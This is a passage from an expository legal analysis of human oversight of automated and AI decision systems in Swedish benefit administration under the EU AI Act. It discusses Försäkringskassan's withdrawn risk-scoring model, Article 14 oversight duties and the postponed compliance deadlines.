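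Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. Enqvist sees a risk that agencies will avoid these duties by buying finished products. An agency still counts as the provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought. The loophole matters less for Försäkringskassan, where a unit of about 25 people develops the agency's own AI tools.

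Rule-based systems make most of the fully automated decisions. One defence of regulating them less than AI is that they are easier to inspect, and Enqvist agrees that they generally carry less risk. However, she cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which estimated people's debts by averaging their income over time. This simple calculation produced about 433,000 faulty notices before the government abandoned the scheme in 2020, and a law that covers only AI would have done little for the people who received them.

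### A withdrawn system for selecting claims

Försäkringskassan also uses software to select claims for checks, which Enqvist's three studies do not cover. For temporary parental benefit, it used a machine learning model that gave applicants a risk score. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency introduced the system in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation.

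Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained data on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, so the journalists could compare the model's choices with how often different groups actually made mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* reports that the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although women in the random sample did not make more mistakes. Among people who had made no mistake, the model flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background, and those without a university degree more than three times as often as graduates.

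However, the model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background. An agency that cares most about finding mistakes could cite this in the model's favour, but it does not help the people whom the model wrongly selected. The model did worse for women on both measures, since its flags were also slightly less reliable for them than for men.

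The data cover only one benefit in one year, and the journalists had no access to the code or the model's inputs. Lighthouse Reports nevertheless measured how a system treated different groups, which Enqvist's legal analyses do not do. Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis, but replied that wrongly selecting someone for investigation did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. This reply overlooks the burden that the investigation itself places on people before anyone reaches a decision.

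The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 and referred to the journalists' work in its opening letter. Försäkringskassan answered in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. On 18 November, IMY closed the case without deciding whether the system had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, since employers now sent it data on absences.

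The closure did not settle what *OQ v Land Hessen* means for profiling used to detect benefit fraud, a question Enqvist had noted but set aside in her 2024 comparison. If a risk score that triggers an investigation counts as a decision under Article 22, the agency needs a law that authorises the scoring and contains safeguards, even though an official later decides the claim. The question still matters in practice because Försäkringskassan reported in March 2026 that it was developing and evaluating risk-based selection profiles.

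## Human oversight of AI systems under EU law

Försäkringskassan defended its risk scores by pointing out that a human investigator always made the final decision. That defence works only if the investigator can catch the software's mistakes. The AI Act similarly assumes that people can catch the mistakes of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people.

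Enqvist's *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (2023) examines the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The abstract describes the proposal's oversight rule as the first general and sharply worded requirement of its kind in European law. Enqvist asks who must oversee what, and when. She finds the proposal incomplete and in places unclear, and warns against relying too heavily on providers to ensure the conditions for oversight. The EU rewrote parts of the proposal before adopting the Act in 2024, so her criticism applies to some of the final rules more than others.

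### The purpose of keeping a person involved

*Approaching the Human in the Loop* (2022), which Enqvist wrote with Therese Enarsson and Markus Naarttijärvi, is about decisions shared by people and algorithms, the subject of the HYDE project. In such decisions, software may influence the judgment of the people who are supposed to check it.

The 2023 article examines a legal duty to oversee AI systems. Later literature has cited it for the view that oversight protects human autonomy, meaning self-determination. The article's abstract does not mention autonomy and describes oversight more broadly, as a safeguard for "human centrism" in the use of AI. Article 14 does not mention autonomy as a goal either. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

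What counts as successful oversight depends on its purpose. An overseer who makes the results worse has failed if the purpose is to reduce risk, but their judgment may still have value if the purpose is to keep public power in human hands, even when the software would have been more accurate. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) lists system performance, human agency and clear responsibility among the goals scholars have proposed, and considers the benefits hard to demonstrate for any of them.

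### What people must oversee

Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do. According to the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
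- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Some of these tasks concern the whole system and others a single output, and they require different information. Someone who tracks error rates across thousands of benefit claims may notice that the software handles one group badly, but knows nothing about the individual claimants. The official handling a claim has that knowledge but cannot see the pattern across claims. Article 14 does not specify how to divide the tasks between them.

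The list also does not include checking whether a decision is lawful under the rules on the benefit. An official may interpret a score correctly and still have no legal reasons for refusing a claim. National administrative law has to provide for that check.

The Commission's proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones, which is more realistic for a case worker who uses a language model. The EU also added a requirement that oversight be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A benefits agency can therefore oversee a tool that sorts post more lightly than one that assesses work capacity, but it gets little guidance on how much more lightly.

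### When they must do it

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". This wording allows a person to approve each output before it takes effect, check a sample afterwards, or step in only when something looks wrong. Approving each output first may prevent an unlawful refusal of a claim, while a later check may find it after the claimant has gone months without money.

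*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers one reading of Article 14. It distinguishes people who must act for each decision to be made from people who supervise the process and can intervene, and it counts only the second role as human oversight. On this reading, an official who unthinkingly approves every output is part of the decision but does not oversee anything, and a supervisor who looks at far fewer cases may protect people better. Article 14 would also be more demanding in one respect than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems to be mainly about whether a person took part in the decision.

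The distinction is useful but does not settle the timing. Article 14 expressly covers systems that provide information or recommendations to human decision-makers. With decision support such as SAMU, the official who decides the claim may also be the only person who can disregard the output, so one person may have both roles.

The Act specifies when people must check a system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. The legislature was therefore able to write an exact rule for biometric identification, but it wrote none for social benefits.

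### Who must do it

The final Act improved most on the proposal in its rules on who oversees the system. Under the proposal, the organisation using a system had no oversight duty of its own and only had to follow the provider's instructions. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that a provider willing to take regulatory risks could write instructions that demanded little oversight, and the user would not be liable for following them. An earlier, leaked version of the proposal had required measures to ensure that overseers could decline to use a system without fearing negative consequences. The Commission removed this from its official proposal and mentioned the overseers' competence, training and authority only in the recitals, which are not binding.

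Article 26 of the final Act obliges deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An agency that gives the task to an untrained case worker, or to one who may not depart from the software's proposal, breaches its own duty under the Act. The Act does not restore the protection against negative consequences, but an official who risks criticism for slow work whenever they override the system arguably lacks the necessary authority or support.

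Enqvist's worry about providers still applies to much of the final text. The provider identifies the oversight measures, both those it builds into the system and those it leaves to the deployer. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, but for the purpose of implementing the measures the provider has indicated. Providers of most high-risk systems outside biometrics also assess for themselves whether they meet the Act's requirements. According to VDE, a German technology organisation, however, providers must verify the oversight measures as part of their risk management and include an assessment of them in the technical documentation. An authority investigating a system can therefore examine this documentation, but nobody outside the company has to examine it before the system first affects a claimant.

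An agency that develops its own software, as Försäkringskassan often does, is both provider and deployer. It does not depend on an outside supplier, but the staff who design the oversight and those who carry it out answer to the same management.

*Judges-in-the-loop* examines what happens if courts make the judges who use a decision support system responsible for overseeing it. These judges review each output and decide whether to follow it. This arrangement would also be convenient for a benefits agency, since its officials are already there. However, even a well-trained official who sees one output at a time is badly placed to find a fault that shows only across many cases. In the chapter on Sweden for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Enqvist asked the government to look into these choices about who oversees a system, and the final Act leaves most of them to agencies.

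### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Even clear answers to Enqvist's three questions would not guarantee that oversight works. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux draws on empirical research suggesting that people are unreliable overseers because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers can fail. Enqvist's 2023 criticism is about trust in providers, but it follows from Laux's argument that moving responsibility from providers to users is not enough unless someone also checks how those users perform.

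Automation bias is one reason for this. An overseer may accept a wrong output because they have stopped looking for mistakes, or because the screen directs their attention elsewhere. People can also reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Researchers still debate the evidence on both tendencies. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions too optimistic, and warns that relying on these assumptions can harm individuals.

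Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a modest remedy. An official with ten minutes for a long medical file may know about automation bias and still read only the highlighted passages. More time, a different screen layout or a lower case load might help more, but these depend on the workplace, over which the provider has little control.

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell good oversight from bad. Two offices use the same system to propose whether to grant or refuse a benefit. In each office, the system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. The officials in both offices have completed the same training and can override any proposal. In each office, they reverse 50 proposals.

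In the first office, only 10 of the 50 reversed proposals were wrong. The officials missed another 40 mistakes and turned 40 correct proposals into wrong decisions, which left 80 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if there had been no oversight. In the second office, 40 of the reversed proposals were wrong. The officials missed 10 mistakes and introduced 10, which left 20 wrong decisions. The two offices look identical to an inspector who checks training records, the override function and the share of proposals that officials reverse. To find the difference, someone would have to decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the proposal or the first decision.

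Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe compliance testing as a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A version of their paper titled *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* adds that the requirements depend on context, that some of the standards are hard to make measurable, and that it is unclear when a test needs updating. For instance, a good result for dental subsidies would reveal little about sickness compensation, and a software update or staffing change could make the result obsolete.

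This is a problem for the Act because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. Whether oversight is effective is an empirical question, so legal analysis alone cannot show which of the two offices complies.

### The postponed deadlines

Article 14 does not yet apply to any high-risk system. The EU postponed it through the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III of the Act, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include those that assess eligibility for benefits. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

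One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. Standards are meant to translate the legal requirements into concrete procedures, so they could provide some of the answers that Enqvist found missing in the proposal. But they could also turn effective oversight into a checklist that both offices in the example would pass.

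Public authorities may have even longer to make high-risk systems already in use comply, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030. Until the new duties apply, a claimant in Sweden has to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law.

### Oversight by design

Some scholars doubt that legislators should rely so heavily on the individual overseer. Before the Act, Riikka Koulu warned that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Koulu writes in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that oversight appeals to lawyers partly because it is easy to implement and observe. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling compare Article 14 of the proposal with Article 17, on quality management. They argue that for public administration the legislator should concentrate on mandatory quality management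 systems, which are fixed routines for testing a system, documenting problems and correcting them. In the final Act, Article 17 binds only providers, so it does not impose this duty on an agency that buys a finished system.

Quality management would address the lack of checks on automated decisions that the Swedish National Audit Office had found. It works particularly well for repeated faults, because routine tests can reveal patterns that no single file shows. It is less help to a claimant whose circumstances are unlike any test case. That claimant needs an official who will read the file and has the power to override the system's output. Because the two methods catch different mistakes, a benefits agency has reason to use both.

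Enqvist's most recent work on the subject considers oversight at the design stage. *Towards 'Oversight by Design'* (Enqvist, Motzfeldt and Suksi, December 2025) is a three-page editorial introducing an issue of the *European Review of Digital Administration and Law*. It covers the legal foundations for effective oversight in automated public administration, and is followed by a longer article by Enqvist and Hanne Marie Motzfeldt. The editorial's subtitle refers to automated administration rather than AI, a wider scope that would include the rule-based systems Article 14 probably leaves out.

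The phrase "oversight by design" resembles the GDPR's "data protection by design", which obliges organisations to build safeguards into their data processing from the start. In a benefits system, it could mean that the software sends a random sample of claims to a second official who cannot see its output, or alerts a supervisor when refusals suddenly rise for one group. An agency can add such functions cheaply while developing a system, but adding them to one it has already bought may be expensive or impossible.

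Design is also where providers have the most control, which raises Enqvist's 2023 concern again. If the law only requires a system that people *can* oversee, the provider decides what they will be able to see. An agency could instead specify in the purchase contract which data its overseers need and which tests the system must pass. To do that, the agency has to know before buying the system who will oversee it, when, and what they will look for.
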